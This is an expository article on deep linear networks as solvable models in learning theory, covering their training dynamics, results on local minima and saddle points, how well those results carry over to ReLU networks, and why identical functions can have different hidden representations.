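# Linear networks as models of representation learning, and what they can and cannot show

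## What a linear network is and why it is studied

A linear network is a neural network without nonlinear activation functions. An ordinary network passes its input, a list of numbers, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix of adjustable numbers, called weights, and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each result. One common function is ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative values to zero. A linear network only does the multiplications, so its output is the input multiplied by a product of matrices. Training changes the weights in many small steps that lower a measure of error called the loss.

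A linear network has little practical use, because a single matrix could do the same job as the whole stack of matrices. Theorists study it because training several matrices together is quite different from training one, and because they can often solve a linear network exactly, which they can rarely do for an ordinary network. But the networks people use in practice are nonlinear, so it is unclear how much of each solution still holds when activation functions are added.

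### Definitions

The smallest linear network with a hidden layer has two weight matrices. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, write it as

ŷ = W₂W₁x

where x is the input vector, W₁ holds the input weights, W₂ holds the readout weights and ŷ is the output. The vector in the middle, h = W₁x, lists the activities of the hidden units. It is the hidden representation of x. A deep linear network has more matrices, ŷ = W_L⋯W₂W₁x, and a hidden representation after each of them except the last.

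Suppose there are P training examples, each pairing an input xₙ with a desired output yₙ. The squared-error loss is half the average squared distance between what the network produces and what it should produce:

L = (1/2P) Σₙ ‖ŷₙ − yₙ‖²

Expanding the squared error shows that the data affect training through only two matrices. The input covariance matrix Σxx averages the product of every pair of input components (it is strictly a covariance only when the inputs have mean zero). The input-output correlation matrix Σyx averages the product of every output component with every input component. A linear network with given starting weights will therefore train identically on any two datasets that share both matrices. This makes the mathematics tractable but seriously restricts the model, because structure in the data beyond pairwise correlations has no effect on training.

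If the hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers, the loss is as low as possible exactly when W₂W₁Σxx = Σyx. The weights that satisfy this equation form the solution manifold.

The singular value decomposition breaks Σyx into independent pieces:

Σyx = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece, called a mode, pairs an input pattern v with an output pattern u, and its singular value s gives its strength. For example, a task with two inputs and two outputs might have a Σyx with 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it. The strong mode, with s = 3, pairs "both inputs up" with "both outputs up". The weak mode, with s = 1, pairs "first input up, second down" with the same pattern at the output. If the inputs are whitened (uncorrelated, with equal variance, so that Σxx is the identity matrix), these modes describe the task completely, and the ideal network triples the first pattern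 and passes the second unchanged.

A description of hidden representations should not depend on how the units are arranged, so the usual choice is the representational similarity matrix, HᵀH, where the columns of H are the hidden representations of all the inputs. Each entry is the inner product of two inputs' hidden representations. Suppose two inputs produce the hidden vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1). Rotating both by a quarter turn gives (0, 1) and (−1, 1). This changes every unit's activity for at least one input, but the inner products are still 1 and 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it.

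Last comes training itself. Gradient descent moves the weights a small step at a time in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and gradient flow is its limit for very small steps, in which the weights follow smooth curves. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, who count rows of units and so call this a three-layer network, derived the equations for those curves. Up to a choice of time unit they are

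dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σyx − W₂W₁Σxx)

dW₂/dt = (Σyx − W₂W₁Σxx)W₁ᵀ

The term in brackets is the part of the task the network has not yet fit. Each layer's weights change in proportion to this remaining error multiplied by the other layer's weights. When expanded, the right-hand sides contain products of three weights, so training is nonlinear even though the model is linear in x.

### One weight per layer

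Shrinking each layer to a single number makes all of this visible. Take one training example, x = 1 with target y = 1. The output is w₂w₁ and the loss is

L = (w₂w₁ − 1)²/2

The loss is zero wherever w₂w₁ = 1, which is a hyperbola with one branch through (1, 1) and the other through (−1, −1). The origin is halfway between those two points, and the loss there is 1/2. A convex (bowl-shaped) function is never higher at a midpoint than at both ends, so this loss is not convex.

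The slope of the loss is w₂(w₂w₁ − 1) with respect to w₁ and w₁(w₂w₁ − 1) with respect to w₂. Both slopes are zero at the origin, which is a saddle point. Setting both weights to 0.1 lowers the loss from 0.5 to about 0.49, while setting them to 0.1 and −0.1 raises it to about 0.51. A model with one weight and loss (w − 1)²/2 has no saddle point. In the 2025 lecture *Models of representation learning dynamics*, Saxe plots the error for chains of one to five equal weights, and the curve is flat at zero for all but the one-weight chain.

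*Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (Cohen and Razin, 2024) shows that the same holds well beyond this toy example, with a two-line proof for any depth. When all the weights are zero, the gradient is zero, and a convex function is at its global minimum wherever its gradient is zero. The loss therefore cannot be convex unless the zero map is the best solution.

Under gradient flow the two weights obey

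dw₁/dt = w₂(1 − w₂w₁)

dw₂/dt = w₁(1 − w₂w₁)

Multiplying the first equation by w₁ and the second by w₂ makes their right-hand sides identical. The squares w₁² and w₂² therefore grow at the same rate, so their difference, w₂² − w₁², never changes. Saxe and colleagues trace this to a symmetry of the loss, which stays the same when one weight is multiplied by a factor and the other is divided by it. By Noether's theorem, a result from physics, a symmetry of this kind yields a conserved quantity.

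The conserved quantity determines where training ends. If the weights start at (0.1, 0.1), the difference is zero and they converge to (1, 1). If they start at (0, 2), the difference is 4 and they converge to roughly (0.49, 2.06). Both trained networks compute the same function, but the hidden activity for x = 1 is 1 in the first and 0.49 in the second. Weights that start on the line w₁ = −w₂ converge to the saddle and stay there, though any small push off the line lets them escape.

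Multiplying the weights also changes the timing of learning. If the weights start equal, their product u obeys du/dt = 2u(1 − u), whereas a lone weight obeys dw/dt = 1 − w. A lone weight starting near zero moves fastest at the start, so it reaches 0.1 almost at once and then takes 2.2 units of time to reach 0.9. The product grows at a rate roughly proportional to its size while it is small, so from u = 10⁻⁶ it takes about 5.8 units to reach 0.1, then the same 2.2 to reach 0.9. Long plateaus followed by sudden improvement are common when training nonlinear networks, and in this example multiplication alone produces the same pattern.

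For full matrices, the conserved quantity is W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ. Cohen and Razin prove that gradient flow preserves the corresponding expression for every adjacent pair of layers in a deeper network. When this quantity is zero, the weights are called balanced, and the two matrices have the same nonzero singular values. Weights that start close to zero are nearly balanced and remain so during training.

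Other parts of the scalar example are harder to generalise to matrices. Matrix products depend on order, and the singular vectors generally change during training along with the singular values, as the survey *Compressive Sensing* (2026) points out. Exact solutions therefore tend to assume whitened inputs and specially chosen initial weights. The results depend on these assumptions, which can fail even when the network is linear.

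Researchers still use the scalar chain. *On the stability of learning* (Vastola, 2026) uses the longer version, y = w_L⋯w₁x, to study brains, where a synapse may receive its error signal only occasionally. If the signals come too rarely, the weights fluctuate without bound even though their average converges to the right answer. Vastola examined whether depth makes this worse. Near the solution with all weights equal, and with no penalty on large weights, the lowest safe arrival rate is (v/2)W*^(2−2/L), where v is the variance of the input and W* is the factor the chain must learn. When W* = 1, this rate does not depend on the depth L, and for other values it approaches a finite limit as L grows.

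### Linear in the input, or linear in the weights

Theorists also use a second simplification with a confusingly similar name. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, set the two side by side. A linear network is linear in its input x. A linearised network starts from an ordinary nonlinear network f and replaces it with a straight-line approximation in its weights θ, taken around their starting values θ₀:

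f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f is the list of derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. This model can be as nonlinear in x as the original, but training it is ordinary linear regression on a fixed set of features, the derivatives at the starting weights θ₀. The inner product of those features for two inputs, ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀), is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for the other.

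Linearising the two-weight example around starting weights (a₁, a₂) changes the output from w₂w₁x to (a₁a₂ + a₂(w₁ − a₁) + a₁(w₂ − a₂))x. The hyperbola of solutions becomes a straight line, the saddle disappears and the loss becomes convex. The kernel is (a₁² + a₂²)xx′. At a₁ = a₂ = 0, the kernel is zero and the linearised model cannot learn, whereas the original network can learn once its weights are moved slightly away from zero.

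Some real networks behave like their linearised versions. In very wide networks with a standard scaling of the initial weights, each weight changes so little during training that the hidden representations stay almost the same, yet these small changes add up to a large change in the output. This is called the lazy regime. In the rich regime, hidden representations change substantially to fit the task. A theory of the lazy limit can explain much about which functions a network will fit, but little about how hidden representations form, because they do not form in that limit. Linear networks can train in either regime, which is the main reason to prefer them for studying representation.

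So each simplification keeps one of a real network's two nonlinearities and drops the other. Simon and colleagues list finding a general solvable model with both as their first open problem. Only special cases exist so far.

### What depth cannot add

In a linear network, every hidden representation, at any depth, is a fixed matrix times the input. A linear readout R of the hidden layer W₁x computes R(W₁x) = (RW₁)x, which is also a linear readout of the raw input. The layers can stretch, shrink, rotate or discard directions of the input, but no training method can enable them to make a distinction available to a linear readout unless some weighted sum of the inputs already made it.

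Depth therefore doesn't expand the set of functions the network can compute, and a narrow hidden layer shrinks it by limiting the rank of the product. Saxe and colleagues acknowledge that a linear network "will underfit and perform poorly on complex real world problems". An image classifier has to separate categories that no weighted sum of pixels separates, and a linear network can't be used to explain how the classifier does this.

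The geometry of the hidden layer and the course of training remain open to study, and depth affects both. *The Accuracy Well* (2026), for example, tracks classification accuracy during the training of linear predictors and examines how it changes with the number of factors, even though the predictors can represent the same set of functions at every depth.

### The case for starting with linear networks

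The most modest reason for studying linear networks, given in Saxe's lecture, is that a theory of deep networks with arbitrary nonlinearities looks hopeless. Researchers instead analyse a simpler model that keeps some features of the full problem and can isolate the contributions of depth, data and nonlinearity. A plateau in a linear network proves that plateaus do not require nonlinear activations, though a particular plateau in a ReLU network may still have a different cause.

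The same method can isolate the effect of the training algorithm. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) applies linear-network theory to spectral gradient descent, an idealised version of the optimiser Muon. From small starting weights, gradient flow learns strong modes before weak ones, while spectral gradient descent raises all modes at the same rate until each saturates. Both train the same architecture, so depth alone cannot explain the strict ordering.

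Simon and colleagues compare solvable settings such as linear networks to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, simple systems from which physicists built intuition for much more complicated ones. A sympathetic blog post, *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, traces the oscillator model from the school pendulum to electromagnetic waves in a cavity and on to quantum field theory.

The comparison with the harmonic oscillator slightly overstates the case for linear networks. The oscillator is widely useful because nearly any smooth system close to a stable equilibrium behaves like one. Linear networks have a similar guarantee only in some cases. The activation function tanh is almost a straight line near zero, so a tanh network with small enough weights is nearly linear. ReLU has a kink at zero and looks the same at every scale, so shrinking the weights does not make a ReLU network any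 more linear, and its resemblance to a linear network has to be established case by case.

Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this method should be a rule for research, with researchers first working out what layered multiplication can explain and adding nonlinear activations only when it is not enough. Their central idea is the feedback in the two-weight example, where the size of each layer determines how fast the other changes. They use it to explain several seemingly unrelated phenomena, including the sudden appearance of new skills in large models and grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it generalises. Researchers had once attributed grokking to the peculiarities of algorithmic datasets, and Nam and colleagues take that as a warning against turning to complicated explanations too early. They concede that some phenomena may need nonlinear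 activations, and hold that nobody yet knows which ones do.

Critics question whether insights from linear networks are robust and whether they are useful. *Small Nonlinearities in Activation Functions Create Bad Local Minima in Neural Networks* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) proves that one of the most convenient properties of linear networks fails under the slightest nonlinearity, and warns that insights from them "may not be robust". *Quick paper review*, a LessWrong post on the paper by Simon and colleagues, objects that this whole style of theory has mostly explained things already known from experiment. The reviewer allows one clear exception, the rules for carrying training settings over from small models to large ones. The reviewer adds in the comments that a toy model of multilayer linear networks yields much of that result, which is a narrow point in favour of linear networks.

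### Four ways a result can carry over

Much of this disagreement comes from people asking for different things when they ask whether a linear result "carries over" to nonlinear networks.

The strictest standard requires a theorem about linear networks to remain provably true when activation functions are added back. A single counterexample is enough to show that a theorem fails this standard, and Yun and colleagues found one.

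For a quantitative prediction, a formula from the linear model only has to match measurements on a nonlinear network within some error. Nam and colleagues reproduce an example built on many small tasks, some far more frequent than others. Each task is to determine whether an odd number of particular input bits are on. The solvable model gives each task k a term a_k b_k g_k(x), with two trainable weights and a fixed function g_k that already computes the answer. After calibration on the first task alone, the model predicted when a two-layer ReLU network would acquire the later ones as training time, data or network size grew. The match is impressive, but the functions g_k were built into the model, while the ReLU network had to learn them. The model therefore predicts when skills appear without showing how a network constructs them.

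When a qualitative pattern carries over from a linear network to a nonlinear one, the shape or the order of events stays the same, but the numbers may change. Saxe and colleagues found that a tanh network learned the modes of one dataset along curves much like those of the linear solution, but they cautioned that the agreement was "likely to be problem dependent".

The fourth possibility is that the cause identified in the linear network also operates in the nonlinear one. Matching curves are weak evidence for this, because different causes can produce the same curve. A better test is to change the supposed cause in a nonlinear network, which should change the outcome if the linear account carries over. Nam and colleagues cite an experiment of this type by Kumar and colleagues. In the linear account, grokking occurs because the network's initial outputs are too large relative to the target,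 which keeps the network in the lazy regime. Scaling the output down removed the delay in generalization, both in a two-layer network trained on handwritten digits and in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition.

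## Local minima in linear and nonlinear networks

Gradient descent can stop at a local minimum, a point where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. A local minimum is bad, or spurious, if some other setting of the weights has a lower loss. Convex losses have no bad local minima, but neither linear nor nonlinear networks have convex losses. By the late 1980s, simulations had convinced many researchers that bad minima rarely caused trouble, but they had no mathematical result to support this until one was proved for linear networks.

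### One hidden layer

In *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, Baldi and Hornik (1989) proved that, for a linear network with n inputs, n outputs and a hidden layer of p ≤ n units, every local minimum of the squared-error loss is a global minimum. The proof assumes that Σxx is invertible and that Σ = ΣyxΣxx⁻¹Σxy has n distinct positive eigenvalues, where Σxy is the transpose of Σyx. Σ is the covariance of the best unrestricted linear model's predictions.

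A layer of p units can carry at most p independent patterns. Baldi and Hornik showed that every critical point (a point where the gradient is zero) at which the network uses all p corresponds to a choice of p eigenvectors of Σ. The network makes the best linear prediction and keeps only the part that lies along the chosen eigenvectors. With the loss from the previous section,

L = ½(tr Σyy − sum of the chosen eigenvalues)

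where tr Σyy is the average squared length of the targets. Choosing the p largest eigenvalues gives the global minimum. Every other choice gives a saddle, as does every critical point that uses fewer than p patterns.

In the earlier task, the inputs are whitened and the two modes have strengths 3 and 1, so the eigenvalues of Σ are the squared strengths, 9 and 1. If the targets are an exact linear function of the inputs, tr Σyy is 10. A network with one hidden unit then has a loss of 0.5 if the unit carries the strong mode and 4.5 if it carries the weak mode. The weak-mode solution isn't a local minimum, because rotating the unit's output pattern by an angle θ towards the strong mode, with the best input weights for each angle, gives a loss of 4.5 − 4 sin²θ, which falls as soon as the rotation begins.

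### Any depth

Baldi and Hornik stated without proof that the same result holds for more hidden layers. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that every local minimum is global for squared error, at any depth and with hidden layers of any width. The proof assumes that Σxx and Σyx have full rank, that there are no more outputs than inputs, and that Σ has distinct eigenvalues. Lu and Kawaguchi (2017), in *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima*, simplified the proof and removed the eigenvalue condition.

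*Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (Laurent and von Brecht, 2017) removed all the conditions on the data and extended the result to any convex differentiable loss, including the cross-entropy loss common in classification. But it excluded networks with bottlenecks, which are hidden layers narrower than both the input and the output.

Their proof is short. Let f(A) be the loss of a single-layer model with weight matrix A, so that the two-layer loss is f(W₂W₁), and let G be the gradient of f at A = W₂W₁. At any critical point of the two-layer loss,

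W₂ᵀG = 0 and GW₁ᵀ = 0

We want to show that G = 0 at a local minimum. If G = 0, the product W₂W₁ is a critical point of the single-layer model, and therefore a global minimum because f is convex. We assume that the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input (the other case follows by transposing everything).

If W₁ sends no nonzero input to zero, the second equation already forces G = 0. Otherwise there is some direction u in the hidden layer that W₁ never produces, so uᵀW₁ = 0. Adding δwuᵀ to W₂, for any output vector w and any small number δ, then leaves the product W₂W₁ unchanged. If the original point was a local minimum, the new point is one too, because it has the same loss and lies inside the region where nothing is lower. Its gradient must therefore also be zero:

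(W₂ + δwuᵀ)ᵀG = 0

Subtracting W₂ᵀG = 0 leaves δu(wᵀG) = 0. This holds for every w, so G = 0. For deeper networks, Laurent and von Brecht repeat the argument one layer at a time.

The two-weight example shows how this argument rules out a saddle as a local minimum. At the origin, raising w₂ to 0.1 leaves the loss at 1/2 but changes the slope with respect to w₁ from 0 to −0.1, so a nearby point has lower loss and the origin is not a local minimum. Yun and colleagues independently proved a version that can also be used to classify critical points. Under the same conditions, a critical point is a global minimum if G = 0 and a saddle otherwise.

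The loss has to be differentiable. Laurent and von Brecht's counterexample is, apart from a constant, f(a, b) = |a| + max(1 − b, 0), with one input weight W₁ and two readout weights W₂. At W₁ = 0 and W₂ = (1, 0), the loss is 1, although the best possible loss is 0. Changing W₁ to a small number ε adds |ε| to the loss, and small changes to W₂ can offset only a small fraction of this increase.

### Saddles can still stop training

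These theorems describe the shape of the loss and do not guarantee that training converges to a minimum. Training the two-weight network, for instance, can converge to its saddle. Baldi and Hornik warned that gradient descent could get stuck at a saddle, but thought it unlikely in practice, since updates based on one or a few examples don't follow the true gradient exactly. In a companion paper, Baldi added that saddles with lower error are harder to escape because fewer directions lead down from them.

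Deeper linear networks can have flatter saddles. Kawaguchi proved that every saddle in a network with one hidden layer has a direction of negative curvature, along which the loss falls with the square of the distance moved, but that some saddles have no such direction when there are two or more hidden layers (three or more weight matrices). In a chain of three weights with target 1, the loss near the origin is about 1/2 − w₁w₂w₃. Setting all three weights to 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.001, compared with 0.01 for a chain of two. The standard guarantees that an algorithm will escape a saddle in reasonable time require negative curvature, and Kawaguchi left the flatter saddles as an open problem.

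Saddle points can make a network impractical to train even when its loss has no bad minima. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) studied tree tensor networks in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*. These networks replace a linear network's chain of matrices with a tree of maps that can multiply several inputs together, so they can compute nonlinear functions. If the network can represent the target exactly, every local minimum that meets a minimum-norm condition (a generalisation of balanced weights) is global. But the possible targets include parity functions, which indicate whether an odd number of bits in some unknown subset are on, and gradient descent cannot learn these in a number of steps polynomial in the number of bits. For parity on n bits, Furman and colleagues found a saddle at a half-learned solution that becomes flatter as n grows: the loss falls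 no faster than about the (n/2)th power of the distance moved.

### Constructing a bad minimum in a ReLU network

The survey *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) describes the linear theorems as early but weak evidence for the hypothesis that every local minimum is also global in practical networks. Kawaguchi's paper extended its analysis to ReLU networks, but it assumed that each path through the network switches on or off at random, independently of the inputs and weights. Averaging over those switches turns the ReLU network into a linear one. Kawaguchi himself calls this independence assumption unrealistic when discussing the earlier work that introduced it.

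Yun and colleagues proved that the hypothesis is false for nearly all datasets. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of at least two units, a single output, biases and squared error. The activation function can be ReLU or any other function made of two lines that meet at zero, with a positive slope for positive inputs and a different, nonnegative slope for negative inputs. The slopes can be nearly equal, such as 1.001 and 1. If the inputs are all distinct and no linear function fits the data perfectly, the network has infinitely many bad local minima, each with the same loss as the best linear fit.

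The inputs 0, 1 and 2, with targets 0, 0 and 3, illustrate the construction. The best linear fit is 1.5x − 0.5, which predicts −0.5, 1 and 2.5 and has a loss of 0.25.

1. **Put the data where the units are linear.** Let the first hidden unit compute ReLU(x + 1), which equals 1, 2 and 3 on the data. Let the second compute ReLU(1) for every input and give it a readout weight of zero. Every input to a ReLU is now positive, so the ReLUs change nothing.
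2. **Reproduce the linear fit.** Multiply the first unit by 1.5 and subtract 2. The network now predicts −0.5, 1 and 2.5.
3. **Check small changes.** After any small enough change to the weights and biases, the inputs to both units are still positive at all three points. The network is therefore still a linear function on the data, and no linear function has a loss below 0.25. This is a local minimum.
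4. **Find a better fit.** The network 3·ReLU(x − 1) predicts 0, 0 and 3, so its loss is zero.

If we multiply the first unit's input weight and bias by any positive number and divide its readout weight by the same number, we get another such minimum, so there are infinitely many.

Real data usually don't allow a perfect fit in step 4, so Yun and colleagues use a more general argument. They sort the data by the linear fit's predictions, then use two units facing in opposite directions to shift the lower predictions one way and the higher ones the other. In the example, raising the first prediction by t and lowering the other two by t changes the sum of squared errors from 1.5 to 1.5 − 2t + 3t², which is less than 1.5 for small positive t.

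For tanh, sigmoid and several other activation functions, the paper gives only one counterexample, with three data points and two hidden units. The network can fit the data perfectly but also has a local minimum where it predicts 1/3 for every point. This doesn't show that such minima are common for tanh networks.

### Whether training ends in a bad minimum

A bad minimum does no harm if training never reaches it, and random initial weights seldom place every example on the linear side of every unit, as the construction does. The construction's minima are also flat, so the loss is not higher at every nearby point. In the example, the bend in the first unit can move from x = −1 to x = 0 without changing the loss, and moving it further lets the loss fall. Gradient descent would not find this route, because the gradient is zero along the flat stretch. Yun and colleagues note that earlier work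 rules out bad minima with higher loss at every nearby point once a network has at least as many hidden units as training examples.

In experiments, extra width also made training more likely to reach the global minimum. In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) trained "student" ReLU networks on targets generated by a fixed "teacher" ReLU network with 17 hidden units. They followed gradient flow from 10,000 random starts, using the average loss over all Gaussian inputs. A student with 17 units can match the teacher exactly, but only 13% of runs reached the global minimum. With 18 units, 59% did, and with 19, 99.6% did.

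In these bad minima, some student units point away from the teacher units they should match, and the other units compensate, which cancels the gradient that would turn the misaligned units around. At width 17, 28% of runs ended in minima with a single misaligned unit. One extra unit eliminated these minima, but some with two or more misaligned units remained. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the paper's separate comparison of training methods gives 77.5% for ordinary gradient descent at width 19. Extra width also greatly improved results in that comparison.

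In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) trained networks of one to five hidden units on a regression task with finite data. Without biases, 10% to 30% of runs stopped at a flat local minimum where two units had identical input weights, so the network computed only what a smaller one could. Adding biases removed almost all of these minima, but many runs with biases ended in long channels, where the loss keeps falling extremely slowly while two readout weights grow without limit in opposite directions. These channels are easy to mistake for ordinary local minima, so a flat loss curve is poor evidence that training has reached a local minimum.

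Finite samples can also create local minima that the average loss doesn't have. Near a saddle, the average loss might look like −z², where z is the distance moved in the downhill direction. If the activation function has a kink, a finite sample can add a term such as a|z|, which makes z = 0 a local minimum for any positive a. *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (2026) proves that, in the nonsmooth problem it studies, the probability of at least one such minimum stays above 0.136 however large the sample is. The percentages from Huang and colleagues may therefore not hold for a ReLU network trained on a fixed dataset.

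Theorems about training itself give mixed results. *Convergence to good non-optimal critical points in the training of neural networks* (2022) gives conditions under which the expected final loss of gradient descent from one random start is at most a constant times a negative power of the width. Wide networks may therefore reach a low loss without reaching the global minimum. Do, Jentzen and Riekert proved in *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (2025) that for any fully connected ReLU network, common training methods have a positive probability of never reaching the lowest possible loss. The cause is a layer whose units all output zero for every input, which blocks the gradient to the layers before it. They concede that this is a weak conclusion, since the probability may be tiny, but the probability approaches 1 as networks grow deeper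 while their width stays bounded.

Nonlinearity doesn't always create bad minima. In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed a student and a teacher network with two ReLU units each, Gaussian inputs and an angle of at most 90 degrees between the teacher's weight vectors. Every critical point with both student units active is a global minimum or a saddle, and training from typical small starting weights reaches a global minimum. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) proves that gradient descent from moderately small random weights also succeeds when a ReLU network with one hidden layer learns a linear target, even though the loss has saddles without negative curvature.

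The linear theorem does not hold for nonlinear networks in general, but it still shows that multiplying matrices together does not create bad minima under the conditions above. So when a ReLU network has bad minima, the activation function must be part of the cause, and it can be the whole cause. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) gives an example with a single ReLU unit and no second layer. Two of the training inputs have a negative inner product, and the starting weights leave the unit off for the first. While the unit is off, that example contributes nothing to the gradient, and training on the second never turns the unit on for the first. Gradient descent therefore converges to a local minimum that does not fit the first example.

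## Same function, different hidden representations

In a linear network without bottlenecks, every local minimum has the same loss, but two networks at such minima can have very different hidden representations. This matters because researchers often compare hidden representations to judge whether two systems work in the same way. Neuroscientists compare brain recordings with the layers of an image classifier, and machine-learning researchers compare models trained on different data. These comparisons tend to assume that similar hidden representations go with similar functions (the outputs a network gives for each input). Braun and colleagues examined this assumption in two-layer linear networks, where they could write down every solution, and found that two networks can have the same function but different hidden representations, or similar representations but different functions.

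### Two networks with one function

Suppose the training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the task is to multiply the first component by 4 and leave the second unchanged. Both of these networks do so exactly:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of W₁ | (2, 0) and (0, 1) | (2, 1) and (0, 1) |
| Rows of W₂ | (2, 0) and (0, 1) | (2, −2) and (0, 1) |
| Rows of W₂W₁ | (4, 0) and (0, 1) | (4, 0) and (0, 1) |
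| Hidden representation of (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Hidden representation of (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Cosine between the two | 0 | 0.71 |
| Sum of squared weights | 10 | 15 |

In network A, the hidden representations of the two inputs do not overlap. In network B, the input (0, 1) activates both hidden units, and the readout weight of −2 cancels that input's unwanted effect on the first output. A researcher who saw only the hidden layers would conclude that network B treats the inputs as similar and network A does not, although the networks give identical outputs for every input.

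Multiplying W₁ on the left by the matrix Q with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and W₂ on the right by Q⁻¹, turns A into B. Q⁻¹ and Q cancel in the product W₂W₁, so any invertible Q preserves the function. W₁ can therefore be any invertible matrix, and the cosine can take any value strictly between −1 and 1. Only rotations and reflections of the hidden layer preserve all the inner products.

We can even more easily construct two networks with the same hidden representations but different functions, by keeping W₁ from network A and changing W₂.

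### What the training data fix

The solution manifold, where W₂W₁Σxx = Σyx, depends only on Σxx, Σyx and the layer sizes. Braun and colleagues describe the whole manifold by splitting the input space into three parts:

- **Relevant directions** vary in the training data and affect the best linear prediction of the target.
- **Irrelevant directions** vary in the training data but have no effect on that prediction.
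- **Unobserved directions** never vary from zero in the training data.

Consider a network with three inputs, two hidden units and one output. The target is 4x₁, x₂ varies independently of x₁, and x₃ is always zero during training. One solution is

h₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃

h₂ = x₂

ŷ = 2h₁ − 2h₂ = 4x₁ + 2x₃

The relevant input x₁ must reach the output with a total weight of 4. The irrelevant input x₂ can enter the hidden layer if the readout cancels it, which requires a spare hidden direction. The unobserved input x₃ can have any effect on the output, because no training example reveals that effect.

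Braun and colleagues call every such solution a general linear solution. They also pick out three smaller regions of the manifold, each containing the solutions that minimise a further quantity. In the table, the columns of X are the training inputs, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

| Solution | What it minimises among all solutions | Similarity matrix of the training inputs |
|---|---|---|
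| General | Nothing further | Almost any |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | Almost any |
| Minimum representation-norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | ONOᵀ |
| Minimum weight-norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | XᵀVSVᵀX |

The letters in the last column come from two singular value decompositions. USVᵀ is the decomposition of the least-squares map ΣyxΣxx⁺, and MNOᵀ is the decomposition of that map's outputs on the training data. The symbol ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, which replaces the ordinary inverse when some directions are unobserved. The data determine all of these matrices and therefore both formulas.

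In the three-input example, dropping x₃ from h₁ gives a least-squares solution, because the output becomes exactly 4x₁. But the hidden layer still carries x₂, so its similarities depend on an arbitrary choice. A minimum representation-norm solution removes x₂ from the hidden layer, since representing it increases ‖W₁X‖² for no benefit. The hidden layer may still respond to x₃, which adds nothing to ‖W₁X‖² during training. A minimum weight-norm solution removes both x₂ and x₃ from the hidden layer.

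The general form of the input weights shows where the freedom comes from:

W₁ = Q√SVᵀ + Γ₁Pᵢ + Γ₂Pᵤ

Here Pᵢ and Pᵤ keep only the irrelevant and unobserved parts of an input, respectively. Q can be any matrix with independent columns, Γ₂ is arbitrary, and Γ₁ is arbitrary as long as the readout can cancel its effects. In a minimum weight-norm solution, the two Γ terms vanish and Q must be a matrix R with orthonormal columns, which gives W₁ = R√SVᵀ and W₂ = U√SRᵀ. The similarity matrix depends on R only through RᵀR, which is the identity, so the choice of R doesn't affect it. Network A is such a solution with R equal to the identity.

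Braun and colleagues call a hidden representation task-specific if the training data fully determine its similarity matrix, and task-agnostic if the matrix depends on which input weights the network has. The minimum-norm solutions have task-specific representations, while general and least-squares solutions have task-agnostic ones.

An example with 16 items shows how much freedom task-agnostic solutions have. The items have random input vectors, and their targets encode each item's place in a hierarchy of categories. Some weights solve this task while the table of hidden activities, 16 units by 16 items, forms a picture of an elephant. The resulting similarity matrix has plenty of structure, but none of it reflects the categories.

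The two task-specific matrices can also differ from each other. Suppose the second input in the first example is (0, 4) instead of (0, 1), while the map stays the same. The target outputs are then (4, 0) and (0, 4), which are equally long. Network A still has the smallest weights, and its similarity matrix has 4 and 16 on the diagonal, so the longer input has the longer hidden representation. The similarity matrix of the minimum representation-norm solution has 4 and 4 on the diagonal. In general, ONOᵀ is the matrix square root of the table of inner products between the fitted outputs, so it depends on how similar the outputs are. XᵀVSVᵀX depends on both the task and how the inputs are encoded. For whitened inputs, the two matrices are equal up to an overall scale.

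### Consequences for comparing representations

A common way to compare two systems, called linear predictivity, is to use linear regression to predict one system's activity from the other's. Braun and colleagues tested it on random tasks with four training examples, using networks with six inputs, 16 hidden units and two outputs. They moved each network at random through one region of the solution manifold and measured how well its hidden layer predicted another network's.

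On average, networks predicted each other only slightly better when they computed the same function than when they computed different ones. The kind of solution mattered most. Between networks with different functions, predictions were best from least-squares solutions and worst from minimum weight-norm solutions. Even when two networks computed the same function, a task-specific network predicted a task-agnostic one badly.

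How well a linear regression predicts one hidden layer from another depends on the number of independent directions in each. A task-specific layer keeps only the directions used for the two outputs, so it cannot predict the irrelevant directions in a task-agnostic layer. Regression in the other direction is almost guaranteed to succeed because the dataset has only four inputs. A least-squares solution can represent these inputs as four linearly independent vectors, from which a linear regression can fit any targets. High scores from such a layer would therefore not be evidence that the two networks compute the same function. Using many more inputs than hidden dimensions would reduce this problem, but the mismatch in dimensions would remain.

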